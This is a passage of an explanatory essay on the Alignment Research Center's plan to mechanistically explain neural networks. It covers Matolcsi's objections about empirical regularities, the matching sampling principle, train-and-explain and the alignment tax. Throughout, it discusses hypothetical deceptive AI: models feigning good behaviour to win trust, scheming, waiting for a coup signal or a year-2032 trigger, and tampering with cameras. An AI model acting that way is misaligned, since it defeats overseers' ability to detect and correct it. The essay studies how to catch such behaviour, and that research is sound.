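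The explanation of these networks is much less complete. They represent the outputs in groups, according to how many zeros each number has in binary and how many separate runs those zeros form. This makes sense for a generator that rotates bits, but the grouping doesn't explain how the networks predict the next output. Tao and Barkeshli leave a full explanation, and any test on cryptographically secure generators, to future work.

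*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on the Mersenne Twister, another common generator, with its outputs reduced to 8, 12 or 16 bits.

### Learning from more than examples

The theorem about pseudo-random functions assumes that the learner is given only inputs and outputs. A language model is trained on far more, including textbooks that describe AES and MD5 step by step. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested whether gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, could carry out MD5 by following instructions. They gave it a tool for each elementary operation. To hash one short text, the model had to make 196 calls in the right order and carry four 32-bit numbers between calls. If it had a 1% chance of error at each call, it would succeed only about 14% of the time.

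With one provider of the model, 34 of 105 sessions produced a hash, and 21 of those hashes were correct. The other 71 sessions stopped early, looped or were development runs that the researchers abandoned. In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the tools and did the arithmetic, taking a majority vote over three attempts at each step. The pair could still compute the hash. The model therefore needed no special training to compute something that looks random. The explanation is also visible, because the instructions are in the prompt and every intermediate number is in the transcript.

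Training on intermediate steps is another way around the theorem. Dataconomy reports that transformers with up to 12 layers correctly multiplied fewer than 1% of pairs of four-digit numbers after standard training, while a model trained first with written-out working, which was later removed, got all of them right. According to the University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, a two-layer model that had failed reached 99% accuracy once it was also trained to predict running sums. The researchers found that its attention formed a tree-like pattern that stored partial products and retrieved them later.

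A cipher might become learnable in the same way. Bellini and colleagues point out that one round of a cipher does not generally look random, since each output bit usually depends on only some of the input bits. A network trained to predict the state after every round could plausibly learn the whole cipher, including the key. But anyone with that training data could also calculate the key. For AES, comparing the states before and after a round is enough to recover the part of the key used in that round.

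A model can also write a program that computes AES and run it. The weights then don't need to contain the cipher, and an explanation of the model's behaviour has to include the program and the key it uses. Both are easy to read if someone saves the files.

In all three cases, the information that makes the computation possible also helps to explain it, if the explainer has access to that information. This is a reason to watch training, as ARC plans to do, rather than analyse the finished weights, where the intermediate steps may no longer be visible. ARC's plan would still need a record of any programs the model runs later.

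A network could also scramble its inputs with a key taken from its own random starting weights. The theorem does not rule this out, because the network would not have to learn an outside key. The scrambling would be a problem for an estimator only if training came to depend on its particular results, and none of these experiments tested whether this happens.

### How much structure did researchers find?

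In the clearest cases, people have found structure in networks that learned a random-looking computation from examples. The explanations are less complete for more scrambled computations. Networks that learn modular addition have been fully explained, the explanation for linear generators has a gap, and for permuted generators little has been explained beyond how the network represents its outputs. Networks that learn more scrambled computations may be harder to explain, or it may just be that fewer people have worked on them.

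No network is known to have learned a full-strength cipher from the cipher's outputs alone, and none can if the cipher is secure. Training on a cipher's outputs is therefore unlikely to produce the worst cases from cryptography. But this doesn't show that anyone could explain such a network if it arose in another way.

The successes are also a biased sample, like the record of explained coincidences in mathematics. Researchers tend to publish the networks they managed to explain, and they choose tasks whose mathematics they already know. Tao and colleagues knew the generator's formula and that its low bits repeat, so they knew what to look for in the weights. An automatic search on a language model would not start with a list of candidate computations.

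Part of the pattern may still be real. If gradient descent favours computations in which a partial solution already helps, as the correct bits of a sparse parity do, an explainer can look for those partial solutions too. To measure how often this works, researchers would have to choose the networks before knowing whether they could explain them, and then report every failure.

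## What about behaviour that only reflects facts in the data?

Ciphers and modular arithmetic have exact rules, so someone could in principle deduce mathematically how accurate a network trained on them is. But language models also learn from text about the world. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, receives the word "Barack", it predicts "Obama". Its weights contain this association but not the reason for it, which is that voters elected Barack Obama president in 2008. That election was caused by the politics and economy of the time, which had earlier causes going back to the Big Bang.

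David Matolcsi used this example in 2025 to argue that ARC's goal could not be right as stated. He worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and is the former staff member who called the Hadamard conjecture an awkward basis for a safety plan. ARC hoped to explain every phenomenon in a network, but no explanation of GPT-2 can include the history of the world. At some point the explainer has to accept without explanation that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training data. Matolcsi calls such a fact an empirical regularity.

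Accepting too many facts in this way would make the explanations useless. For example, someone could accept as an empirical regularity, without explaining it further, that a network behaves well in every test where the prompt asks it to. But a network that behaves well only to win people's trust would pass the same tests. ARC wants explanations so that it can distinguish that network from one that behaves well because the prompt asks it to.

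This was Matolcsi's biggest worry about finding explanations. He recalled that ARC's researchers often postponed their hardest questions until they had dealt with empirical regularities, and he came to think the project would most likely fail there. He also said he had never fully understood the thinking of Christiano and Mark Xu, who knew the plan best, so he may have missed some of their answers.

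### Why not draw a line?

Matolcsi doubts that anyone can separate a network's own reasoning from the facts it has learned about the world, as one would have to do to explain only the reasoning and accept the facts as given. Some of what a network has learned about the world also needs explaining. If an AI system is waiting for a signal to attempt a coup, the risk depends on how often it will see that signal, so an explanation has to cover how the system represents the situations it will meet after release. A network's reasoning may also have many quirks whose causes the network has never learned, just as people have habits they can't explain. A search that tried to explain every quirk might never reach the dangerous ones.

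According to Matolcsi, ARC planned to search for explanations during training, without drawing a line between behaviour that needs explaining and behaviour that only reflects facts in the data. The search would have a budget set as a percentage of the training compute. A loss function would score the explanation, giving more credit for explaining more important behaviour. The search would start with behaviour that was important and easy to explain, and ARC hoped it would explain everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out. Deciding what such a search should work on is called the problem of capacity allocation.

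The formal language for explanations would then have to treat Matolcsi's two cases differently. "Obama" after "Barack" would work like an axiom, and explaining it would not help the search. But the language would have to make it easy to split good behaviour in tests into smaller claims, such as that the AI wants power and that behaving well in tests helps it get power, if the AI reasons that way. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for building such a language and doubted that it was possible.

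### Apples and the Moon

Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. It uses both facts in its decisions but has learned no theory that connects them. An explanation of its behaviour has to mention both facts, and by most standards it would be better if it derived both from gravity. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon counted Newton's explanation of Kepler's laws of planetary motion among the most appealing examples of explaining narrower regularities by more comprehensive ones. A loss function based on that standard would reward an explanation search for rediscovering Newton's theory.

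That work would be wasted, because the theory plays no part in how the network reaches its decisions. There would also be no limit on how much compute it could take. A network can learn from medical texts that a drug works, even if nobody yet knows why. Searching for the reasons behind such facts could take far more compute than training did, and the compute could run out before the search explained anything related to deception. The example is therefore mainly evidence against the claim that someone can find explanations with a feasible amount of compute.

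A natural remedy is to reward the search only for finding reasons that the network itself has learned. Matolcsi worried that this treats a network too much like a person. ARC was then studying tiny networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and he thought it made no sense to ask what such a network understands.

ARC also considered working backwards from catastrophes. A weaker AI system that developers trust might reliably recognise a stronger system's catastrophic actions if it had enough time to examine each action, although it would be too slow to check every action in everyday use. The two systems together form a single program, and the search only has to find an explanation for why this program rarely reports a catastrophe. The search could then ignore apples and the Moon unless they affected the weaker system's verdict. But ARC had no plan for tracing the verdict back to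 the relevant parts of the stronger system, and Matolcsi did not think this approach had brought ARC much closer to solving capacity allocation.

### Tools, people and goals

Some of the reasons for an AI system's success lie outside its weights. If it solves problems by running Python code, it succeeds partly because the Python interpreter works. Its results also depend on what is on the internet if it uses Google, and on human nature if it talks to people. ARC answered that an explanation needs to include only what the model has learned about these things. Matolcsi could not reconcile this with ARC's aim of explaining what actually happens. If the interpreter had a bug the model had never encountered, such an explanation would show why one would expect correct answers given what the model had learned, but not whether the answers were correct.

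Explanations that cite goals cause a related problem. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop in the morning because the staff are competent and stacking the shelves is their job. He doesn't need to know where they buy the food or how they transport it. In a world full of people and other agents, citing goals is often the only concise way to explain events.

In ARC's vault example, though, an explanation of this kind would hide the danger. If a very competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond, they will show one whether the AI protects the real diamond or tampers with the cameras. The same difficulty arises if the AI hires people or designs another AI to do the job, because you can't tell from their goals what methods they will use. Matolcsi was never sure how much of an explanation ARC would allow to rest on goals.

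### Copying the choices that training makes

In the discussion that followed, one commenter replied that ordinary training solves the same problem. A network doesn't have enough parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, so it has to learn something more general about falling. But it does have to memorise "Obama". Nobody specifies which facts the network should memorise and which it should derive, but gradient descent reaches a workable division by reducing the loss.

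The commenter hoped for a loss function for explanations that would treat a fact as an axiom only to the extent that training does. Apples and the Moon would then stay separate in the explanation if they were separate in the network. Deliberate deception would not become an axiom, because a network that deceives on purpose does so as a result of other things it has learned.

This is a good reply to the gravity example, but Matolcsi did not accept that it dealt with deception. He was not very surprised that networks learn a useful model of the world, since he thinks of training as favouring simple networks that fit the data. That preference doesn't rule out scheming, in which a network behaves well as part of a longer plan. The search for explanations would have to be more selective than training. It would have to explain scheming reliably, even when doing so neither helped account for the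 network's performance nor simplified the explanation, while leaving out the countless other facts that are equally irrelevant to performance. He could not see where that selectivity would come from. The commenter had described what the loss function should achieve, but not how to construct it.

### What Hilton conceded

Jacob Hilton of ARC initially proposed a more limited goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that ARC could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected it to be useful for something even if ARC's specific plans for it changed. Matolcsi answered that even this would probably require a solution for empirical regularities. He suspected that a single method would need a similar solution just to explain a varied set of networks that perform simple algorithmic tasks.

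After more thought and discussion, Hilton agreed that no realistic use in AI alignment could avoid the issue, because any model that might be misaligned will have learned from real data. The only possible exception he reported was estimating how often a formally defined catastrophe occurs on formally defined inputs. One network could generate the inputs from random numbers, and another could decide whether the result was a catastrophe. The failure rate would then be a purely mathematical quantity.

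Hilton did not find this exception compelling, because it was unclear whether anyone could explain even a formally defined event without relying on facts from the model's training data, and because restricting the result to formal inputs and events would limit its value. Matolcsi added that the network generating the inputs would itself have learned from real data, so its behaviour would also rest on brute facts. Another commenter said that if explaining a network while training it takes few resources, developers could explain the generator too, but agreed that the brute facts would still be a problem.

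Hilton still thought empirical regularities were no harder than heuristic explanation itself, and would be easier to study once ARC had defined heuristic explanations. But he accepted that working on both at once was worthwhile to some extent.

### Separating the network from its data

ARC's position became more definite in 2026, when Christiano, once again its executive director, replied to Matolcsi. He said ARC had previously expected to treat even some logical facts as brute. For example, an explanation of a chess program might have taken as given chess players' estimate that a queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano found this worrying because someone could just as easily take it as given that a model tells the truth.

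ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. Suppose a chess program is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen. Christiano says ARC should be able to deduce this figure instead of taking it as given. ARC accepts empirical regularities only when inputs come from an unknown distribution, such as the distribution of human-written text.

Matolcsi's two examples differ in this respect. ARC may learn from samples that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", because this is a fact about text. Whether a network behaves well when asked depends on what the network does with text, so ARC has to deduce it from the weights, taking the learned facts about text as given.

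Christiano also argued that ARC no longer needs capacity allocation to explain the computation, because the advice for its newer estimator, G_m(X|π), has to cover all the structure the network has learned. The search therefore doesn't have to pick out the behaviours that might hide deception, but he acknowledged that this makes the plan look much more ambitious. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

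### Learning about the inputs from samples

The ban by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on extrapolating from samples cannot apply to the inputs. ARC acknowledges that nobody can work out without counting how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice. It argues that learning about the inputs from samples is safe, provided that the analysis of the model remains mechanistic, because nothing has optimised nature to fool people, whereas training may have optimised the model's weights to do so.

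In the simplest case, each input is a number drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose spread is known but whose mean is not. The estimator uses T samples to estimate the mean, then calculates the model's average output over the whole curve. Its squared error is smaller than that of sampling, though both shrink in proportion to 1/T.

For example, suppose the true mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and the model fails whenever the input is above 3. The failure rate is then 0.00135. About seven times in eight, a set of 100 samples contains no failures, so a sampler estimates the rate as zero. The sampler's typical error is 0.0037, which is larger than the rate itself. If the estimator uses the same 100 samples to find the mean, its typical error in the failure rate is only about 0.0005.

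This gain depends on having the right shape for the curve. If one input in a hundred came from a different source and was always above 3, the true failure rate would be more than eight times higher, and 100 samples would have a 37% chance of containing none of these inputs. ARC accepts that it probably needs some prior assumption about the distribution. For realistic data, it suggests assuming that the inputs come from a generative model with unknown parameters. Any such assumption is hardest to check for rare inputs, which matter most for estimating the probability of rare catastrophes.

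The claim that nothing has optimised the data to mislead also has exceptions. The Alignment Research Center mentions data poisoning, where someone plants misleading examples in the training data. Matolcsi's cases of outside tools suggest others. A search engine returns pages that people or AI systems wrote to persuade, and an AI that acts in the world influences what it sees next. The comparison with nature doesn't cover some of these inputs, because they come from sources that have goals.

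### Which facts to learn

ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn, which is a capacity allocation problem. Christiano wants the explanation to include roughly the facts the AI has learned. The AI learned them by reducing its loss, so he expects that learning everything about the environment needed to predict that loss would cover at least everything the AI could have learned.

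The facts would include some about tools, such as that a calculator gives accurate results. ARC would represent the facts as flexibly as a neural network does and train these representations to predict various intermediate quantities. This answers Matolcsi's question about what ARC is trying to explain, which is the AI's actual accuracy. The explanation combines the AI's weights with facts about how its tools really behave.

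The Alignment Research Center also wants the estimator's advice to include every new fact that the model learns. For example, a model might learn that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but damage the ozone layer. An estimator given this fact could detect the danger in a plan to use them, even if no human knew about the damage.

However, the gravity problem could return here, because learning at least as much as the AI did could mean learning much more. ARC also prefers simpler facts, and a law of gravity may be a simpler description than a long list of things that fall or orbit. The search could stop at separate facts about apples and the Moon if those were enough to predict the loss, but Christiano doesn't explain in his reply what would make it stop there.

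Christiano's preference for simple facts is a better answer to the problem of deception. In principle, someone could explain a model's good record entirely by the data, without analysing the model's reasoning. They could suppose that the world produces inputs at random but discards any on which the model would misbehave. But describing this hypothesis requires describing the model, which may have a trillion parameters. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters to describe. Christiano argues that no Bayesian or machine learning system would adopt such a complicated hypothesis about the data. He wants a huge collection of small facts from which ARC can derive the model's performance.

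Sometimes the data can't be reduced to smaller facts. If someone trains a network on the inputs and outputs of a random function, no description of the data is shorter than a table of the function's values. Christiano thinks misaligned networks will be different, because misalignment requires internal machinery for things like planning, memory and inference. The weights determine what that machinery does, so ARC can try to deduce it from them.

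A network could also learn something harmful directly from its data. Suppose its training text contains many dialogues in which a speaker lies after a certain cue. The association between the cue and lying might be as simple as the one between "Barack" and "Obama". An estimator could include it as an unexplained fact and still predict that the network will lie after the cue. But estimating how often the network will lie after release also requires knowing how often the cue will appear, which the training data may not show.

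### Goals after 2026

Christiano's comments on *Returning to ARC* partly answer Matolcsi's worry about explanations that cite goals. He says ARC's system would never report that a chess program is "trying" to win. But it would estimate a lower chance of winning in games where the program wasn't trying, because the explanation would include the mechanisms by which trying leads to winning. Similarly, people could ask the system for the probability that investigating an incident would uncover something horribly wrong. That probability should jump when an AI starts trying to take over.

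The camera problem returns if the AI can take over in a way that investigators would not notice. Christiano suggests asking what people would find if they shut down all AI systems at the most damning moment and ran a big investigation. He thinks answers to questions like this would give ARC most of what it wants, but he considers the approach far from foolproof.

He agrees with Matolcsi that if an AI built another AI, both people and the AI that built it would be uncertain whether the new system was aligned. ARC would offer its methods to AIs doing research, as it does to human researchers, but it doesn't promise that all future systems would be aligned.

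ARC has spent very little time on real data, although it now thinks the problem is a series of bounded technical questions. Christiano defends leaving these until later because he expects that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail to explain networks in well-defined computational settings, where inputs have no unknown source. He expects a chess program to be just as hard to explain mechanistically as a language model. If ARC succeeds in these settings, he says, it could test its ideas about real data fairly quickly. Matolcsi said in 2025 that a method that explained several networks performing different algorithmic tasks would give him hope for realistic cases. But he feared that ARC would avoid the questions that worried him most by concentrating on such tasks.

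## Why might finding the explanation cost no more than training?

ARC claims both that explanations exist and that finding them is no harder than training. Christiano thinks the second claim is much riskier. In *Returning to ARC* he calls it very likely that neural networks are explainable in principle, but gives "less than 50-50" odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His case for pursuing the second claim anyway began as an argument about search, which ARC later developed into a more formal claim about training.

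### Two searches side by side

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC supposes that it has a formal definition of an explanation and a program that scores candidates. Finding an explanation is then a search for a candidate with a high score, much as training is a search for parameters with a low loss, and the same methods could work for both.

Christiano considers a simple behaviour of GPT-3, such as a correlation between the words "happy" and "smile". GPT-3 is an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, and one might hope that a heuristic argument for the correlation needs no more than that. An argument of that size would be far too large for a person to follow, but the compute needed to find it depends on its size relative to the model's.

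Suppose someone finds a model by trying every setting of 20 bits, which takes about a million trials. If the explanation also fits in 20 bits, there are only about a million candidates to score. As long as scoring an explanation takes no longer than testing a model, searching for the explanation takes no longer than searching for the model.

Nobody could train a large network this way, because even 300 bits have more possible settings than the observable universe has atoms. A more realistic method is local search, which tries small random changes to the model and keeps those that lower the loss. If each improvement is a particular change of 10 bits, finding it takes about 1,000 trials, so 1,000 improvements determine 10,000 bits in about a million trials.

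The explanation can keep up with training if a change of at most 10 bits is enough to update it after each improvement to the model. If one update needs 40 bits, that step alone takes about a trillion trials. Local search therefore requires each change to the explanation to be no larger than the corresponding change to the model, in addition to the finished explanation being no larger than the finished model.

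Gradient descent is harder to analyse than local search because it calculates which way to change the weights instead of guessing. Christiano thought that if the argument worked for local search, it would very plausibly work for gradient descent too, but he did not prove that it works for either.

### Gliders in the Game of Life

Christiano then uses the Game of Life to give a counterexample to his own assumption that explanations are no larger than models. The Game of Life is a simulation on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

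These rules take perhaps 200 bits to state. But a correlation in the simulation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, and stating which of those cells are alive takes 250 bits. Searching all 250-bit strings takes about a quadrillion times as long as searching all 200-bit strings. Patterns can be larger still, so there is no limit to how much larger an explanation can be than the rules.

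Christiano's solution starts from a much smaller pattern, the glider, which has five live cells and moves one cell diagonally every four steps. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses gliders to explain why activity at one place on the grid (sensor A) can predict activity at another (sensor B) 100 steps later. A glider moves 25 cells diagonally in that time. Someone who presumed that the two sensors were independent would miss this connection.

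The explanation starts with a glider, which appears in a random starting grid with a probability of about 0.004% per cell. The cells in the glider's path are fairly likely to be empty. If they are, the rules imply that the glider will cross sensor A and reach sensor B 100 steps later. The 0.004% is too low because gliders also form after the start, and the estimated chance of a clear path is too high because the simple argument underestimates how much debris builds up. A better argument could correct both figures.

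Gliders cause a large correlation only because they are common. A random grid contains about one for every 25,000 cells. An explainer that spends as much compute simulating random cells as the model does will come across gliders just as quickly, without having to guess the pattern. The scoring program still has to give the explanation a higher score for mentioning gliders.

The same reasoning applies to a pattern of 250 cells. If each cell starts alive with probability one half, the chance that the pattern is present at a given place at the start is only 2⁻²⁵⁰. The pattern can matter only if the rules tend to produce it from other starting patterns, and then they will also produce it in the explainer's simulation.

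Christiano therefore allows the search for an explanation to use as much compute as finding *and running* the model, rather than only finding it. An explainer can look for structure in the weights during training, and for structure like gliders by running the model. His key conjecture is that this much compute is enough. He says only that this seemed plausible to him and that ARC had not found a clear counterexample.

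### Evidence from mathematics, and what failure would mean

By 2026 Christiano was also citing the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand too. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviour, so ARC hopes it can also find the explanations once someone knows how to set up the search. For a handwritten chess program, Christiano expects that people would have to write part of the explanation by hand, and that this would not be much harder than designing the program.

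This record is better evidence that explanations exist than that they are easy to find, since mathematicians have sometimes taken far longer to explain a pattern than to notice it. But they had no formal definition of an explanation or automatic way to score candidates, and ARC's argument depends on having both.

Christiano also argues that if nobody can find explanations efficiently, alignment may have a deeper problem. Suppose a model predicts in detail the results of various actions. Some actions keep people safe, and others tamper with the sensors so that people only appear safe. Anyone using the predictions to choose good actions needs an efficient way to tell the two kinds apart.

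If there is no efficient way to find such a test, even perfect labels for arbitrarily complex situations would not be enough to train an AI to report whether people are safe. Christiano expected that an argument that such tests can be found would more likely than not lead to a similar argument for explanations. He said he had no strong argument for either claim in the worst case. The comparison is therefore mainly a reason to work on the problem, and only weak evidence that it has a solution.

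### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC replaced the general hope for explanations with a more precise standard, the matching sampling principle. In that year's version, each network architecture M has its own estimator G_M. Given a network's parameters θ, a context c, advice π and an error tolerance ε, G_M estimates the average of the network's output M_θ(c, x) over inputs x. G_M must be mechanistic, and for every θ there must be advice, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ's length, that lets G_M match the accuracy of sampling the network 1/ε² times in about the same time.

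The quantity 1/ε² plays the same role as the computing budget m in ARC's 2026 notation, so a smaller ε requires more accuracy but allows more time. For example, ε = 0.01 allows time for about 10,000 runs. If the network returns 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest in every context, the variance is 1/4, so the squared error may be at most 0.000025, or a typical error of 0.005.

Plain sampling already meets the limits on time and error without any advice, so the principle is only substantive because it requires the estimator to be mechanistic. ARC has not formally defined this requirement. ARC wants it because it expects a mechanistic estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better on highly structured networks.

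The limit on the length of π affects how much compute the search takes. ARC wants to learn π by gradient descent alongside θ, so a training step for π should take about as long as one for θ. ARC also thinks this length is enough, because it would be an outrageous coincidence for the amount of structure in an object to greatly exceed the object's size.

If the principle is true, it should apply to more sophisticated sampling methods too. A method that uses a random string r to make an unbiased estimate with low variance can be treated as a new architecture whose ordinary input is r. The principle with ε = 1 then implies that some mechanistic estimator does at least as well in about the same time. ARC considers this argument nearly watertight. Wu and colleagues credit Neyman and others with the broad conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match any estimation procedure.

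### Why the questions must be random

The context c prevents the advice π from simply containing the answer, as it could if there were only one average to estimate. Suppose c encodes a chess position and x supplies the random choices in a game between two programs. The average over x is then the probability that one program wins from that position. If c has 200 bits, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible contexts. Since π has to be fixed before c is drawn, advice with a trillion entries could list the answers for only a negligible share of them. To estimate the rest, the estimator needs advice about how the programs play. This works only when there are many contexts, because with ten-bit contexts a table of all 1,024 answers would easily fit into the advice for a large network.

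The principle requires accuracy only on average over contexts c, because a network could treat c as a program and run it on x. An estimator accurate for every c would then have to predict the average output of every program of c's length. It would have to do so without advice about the particular program, because π cannot depend on c, and ARC considers that too much to require.

### Explaining a network while training it

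The principle says only that suitable advice exists. In its train-and-explain version, ARC adds that someone can find the advice at a cost proportional to the cost of training. This version needs three more symbols:

- T is the training algorithm.
- s is a random seed that determines every random choice in training, such as the starting weights and which examples to use at each step. The trained parameters are therefore T(s).
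- E is the explaining algorithm. It receives the same seed and produces the advice E(s).

For every T, there must be an E with Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)), which means that E takes no longer than some fixed multiple of the time T takes. With that advice, the estimator must be mechanistic, keep to the same time limit as before, and satisfy the following inequality for every ε, where "avg" stands for an average and "Var" for the variance:

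avg_c,s[(G_M(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − avg_x M_T(s)(c, x))²] ≤ ε² · avg_c,s[Var_x M_T(s)(c, x)]

The left side is the squared error averaged over both seeds and contexts, so the explanation may be poor in a few training runs if it is good enough in most.

Since E has the seed, it can follow every step of training and build up the explanation as the network develops. Random contexts are needed here too, because otherwise E could use as much compute as training did to run the finished network many times and put the average output into the advice. It cannot do this for every context when there are too many to sample.

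ARC's main version of the principle is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited compute, so T can choose the hardest possible parameters and E can choose the most helpful advice. ARC thinks the principle also holds under any limit on time or memory, as long as the same limit applies to both.

### What a 100% alignment tax means

If E takes exactly as long as T, the alignment tax is 100%. A developer who spends $100 million on training then has to spend another $100 million on finding the explanation. A developer with a fixed budget could instead train with half as much compute and use the rest to find the explanation. If its available compute doubled every year, this would put it about a year behind. ARC considers a 100% tax a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

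The formal limit on E is looser than this, because a "fixed multiple" could be large. If E took 30 times as long as T, the tax would be 3,000%, and explaining the $100 million network would cost $3 billion. But the limit rules out a tax that keeps rising as training runs grow. Suppose the cost of explaining grew with the square of the cost of training, and the two were equal for some small network. For a training run ten times larger, explaining would cost 100 times as much and training only ten times as much, so the tax would be 1,000%. For a run 1,000 times larger, it would be 100,000%. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

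This tax covers only the search for π. Each estimate also takes compute, up to a fixed multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network. Training a model to lower its estimated failure rate would need many estimates, but the developer would not have to repeat the whole search for each one. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano says ARC wants to learn π over the course of training to make sense of the model itself, not to answer particular questions.

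Users need not spend the extra compute each time they run the model. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, developers would probably use the mechanistic estimator to align an ordinary neural network and then deploy only the network.

### Why watch training?

An explainer that watches training may be able to record information before it becomes hard to recover. Analysing the weights only after training would be simpler, but obfuscation could make that hopeless in the worst case. Similarly, someone who multiplies 89 by 97 already knows the factors of 8,633, while someone who sees only the result has to search for them. Nobody knows a practical way to do that search for the product of two primes with several hundred digits each, but someone who watched the multiplication could have written the primes down.

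Watching training could also make the search easier for networks that nobody has obfuscated. In the local search example, an explainer who updated the explanation after each of the 1,000 improvements needed about a million trials. Someone given only the finished model, who had to guess the whole 10,000-bit explanation at once, would face 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Training can find complicated networks only because it works in small steps. An explainer who starts from the finished weights can't follow those steps, even if they search more sensibly than by blind guessing.

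A single training step can be much simpler than the weights it changes. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units has a million weights. In the simplest form of gradient descent, which uses one example at a time, the change to each weight is the product of two numbers. One depends only on the unit and measures how its activity should change, and the other is the strength of the input. So 2,000 numbers describe the change to all million weights.

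An explainer who knows the starting weights can use 200,000 numbers to describe the layer after 100 such steps. Someone who sees only the finished layer has a million numbers, in which the learned changes are mixed with the random starting weights. But after 500 steps the explainer's record of training is as long as the layer, so the explainer has to keep simplifying it as training goes on to get a short explanation.

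*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour by testing, someone would have to invent newspaper articles from 2032 convincing enough to fool the model. If an explainer had recorded the year check as it formed in the weights, nobody would need the articles to find it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks an explainer could probably extract from the training process everything the model learns, including rules of thumb such as which moves to consider in Go when the board has a certain shape. An overseer with this information would know what the model knows. ARC says it is "very loosely correct" to compare this to training a second model that is known to be honest. Developers would still need to train an ordinary network, because they choose its design for performance and the explainer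 learns from its training.

### Compression as advice

An estimator has to be able to use whatever the explainer records. ARC's most concrete proposal is to record a shorter program that quickly unpacks into the network, so that the estimator can analyse that program instead of the network.

Suppose that each of the million weights in the layer is the product of a positive number for its unit and a number for its input. Every unit then computes the same weighted sum of the inputs, multiplied by its own positive number, so the units are either all positive or all negative. If the sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, any ten units are all positive with probability 1/2. An estimator that assumed the ten units were independent would put that probability at 1 in 1,024.

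The pattern that misleads the estimator also lets 2,000 numbers replace the million weights. If those 2,000 numbers have no further pattern, a method designed for random numbers may work on them. ARC hopes that, in general, weights that are very unusual among all possible weights are typical of the weights that some shorter program produces. Compression would then turn a hard case into an average one, and ARC has had more success with average cases.

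ARC would therefore count it as a major step to solve the average case for a design that can carry out any computation. One candidate is the recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly. Random recurrent networks are harder for ARC than the random networks it has already studied, because reusing the same weights can create interesting structure by chance.

Train-and-explain also requires finding the compressed version while the network trains. Useful advice has to be much shorter than the weights and take much less time to unpack than the network took to train. The training code, data and seed determine every weight, but unpacking that description means repeating the training, as with AlphaZero. The finished weights need no unpacking, but they are not compressed.

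The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sees its two ideas as similar because watching training and looking for a short program that produces the network both describe how the network could have come about, but it says it does not fully understand the connection. ARC is also unsure whether an explainer given as much time as training could find the right compression for every structure that training finds, although it thinks the approach is promising enough to explore.

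## Where could searching alongside training cost too much?

A search for explanations can keep up with training only if small changes to the model require only small changes to the explanation. ARC hoped this would hold at every step, but cases where it fails are easy to construct.

### A small change that needs a long explanation

In ARC's Boolean circuit, the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. Suppose that at first the last gate passes on only the top half's output, so the circuit does nothing surprising. Training then changes that gate to an OR, and the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 inputs. A local search would find this one-bit change in about two trials, but the explanation has to grow from nothing to 23 bits, one for the gate and 22 for the pattern that makes the halves opposites. Trying every 23-bit explanation takes about eight million trials.

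The explainer may not be that far behind. The two halves would match by chance only about once in four million attempts, so if training found the match by luck, it needed about that many attempts, and an explainer with similar compute could run a search of almost the required size. If training built the pattern gradually for some other purpose, the explainer could have recorded it as it formed. The example is therefore a reason to record all the structure in a network, as ARC now intends, instead of explaining one behaviour at a time.

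Recording each part of a network may still not be enough. Suppose one part counts the ways to write a whole number n as a sum of four squares. Another part adds up the divisors of n that are not multiples of 4, then multiplies the sum by eight. For n = 2, both get 24. Training then adds a unit that outputs 1 when the two results are equal. The unit always outputs 1 because of Jacobi's four-square theorem. An explainer that had followed every training step would have a full description of both parts but not the theorem. A mechanistic estimator would therefore treat each agreement as a coincidence, while a sampler would soon estimate that the parts always agree.

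This network is contrived, and nobody has shown that training produces anything like it. The train-and-explain claim also limits only the total compute, so an explainer can use more on a hard step if the other steps are easy. But there is little room for exceptions. Suppose training takes 1,000 steps of about 1,000 trials each, a million in all. A single 23-bit update to the explanation would make explaining take about nine times as much compute as training, and a single 30-bit update about a thousand times as much.

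### Lowering the loss without knowing why

Training keeps any change that lowers the loss, but the explainer has to find out why the change helps, and its score may give little guidance. In the Boolean circuit, adding the 15-bit pattern of NOT gates to the explanation hardly lowers the total surprise. The large drop comes only after adding the last 7 bits, for the AND and OR gates. A search that relied on steady improvement would have almost nothing to guide it through the intermediate stage, and guessing all 22 bits together takes about four million trials.

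Training can face the same difficulty. When a network learns sparse parities, the gradient strengthens the right weights long before accuracy improves. A score for explanations might also allow this kind of hidden progress, but nobody can test that until ARC defines one formally.

The explanation also has to be specific enough for its purpose. ARC wants to tell apart a model that predicts a face on camera because a person is standing there and one that predicts it because someone will tamper with the camera. If both predictions are correct, the loss is the same. In a deliberately oversimplified example, ARC imagines a single neuron that represents whether a person is in front of the camera. Researchers could check that the neuron makes the model predict faces and that it is active when they would expect a person to be there. ARC thinks finding the neuron would be the hard part.

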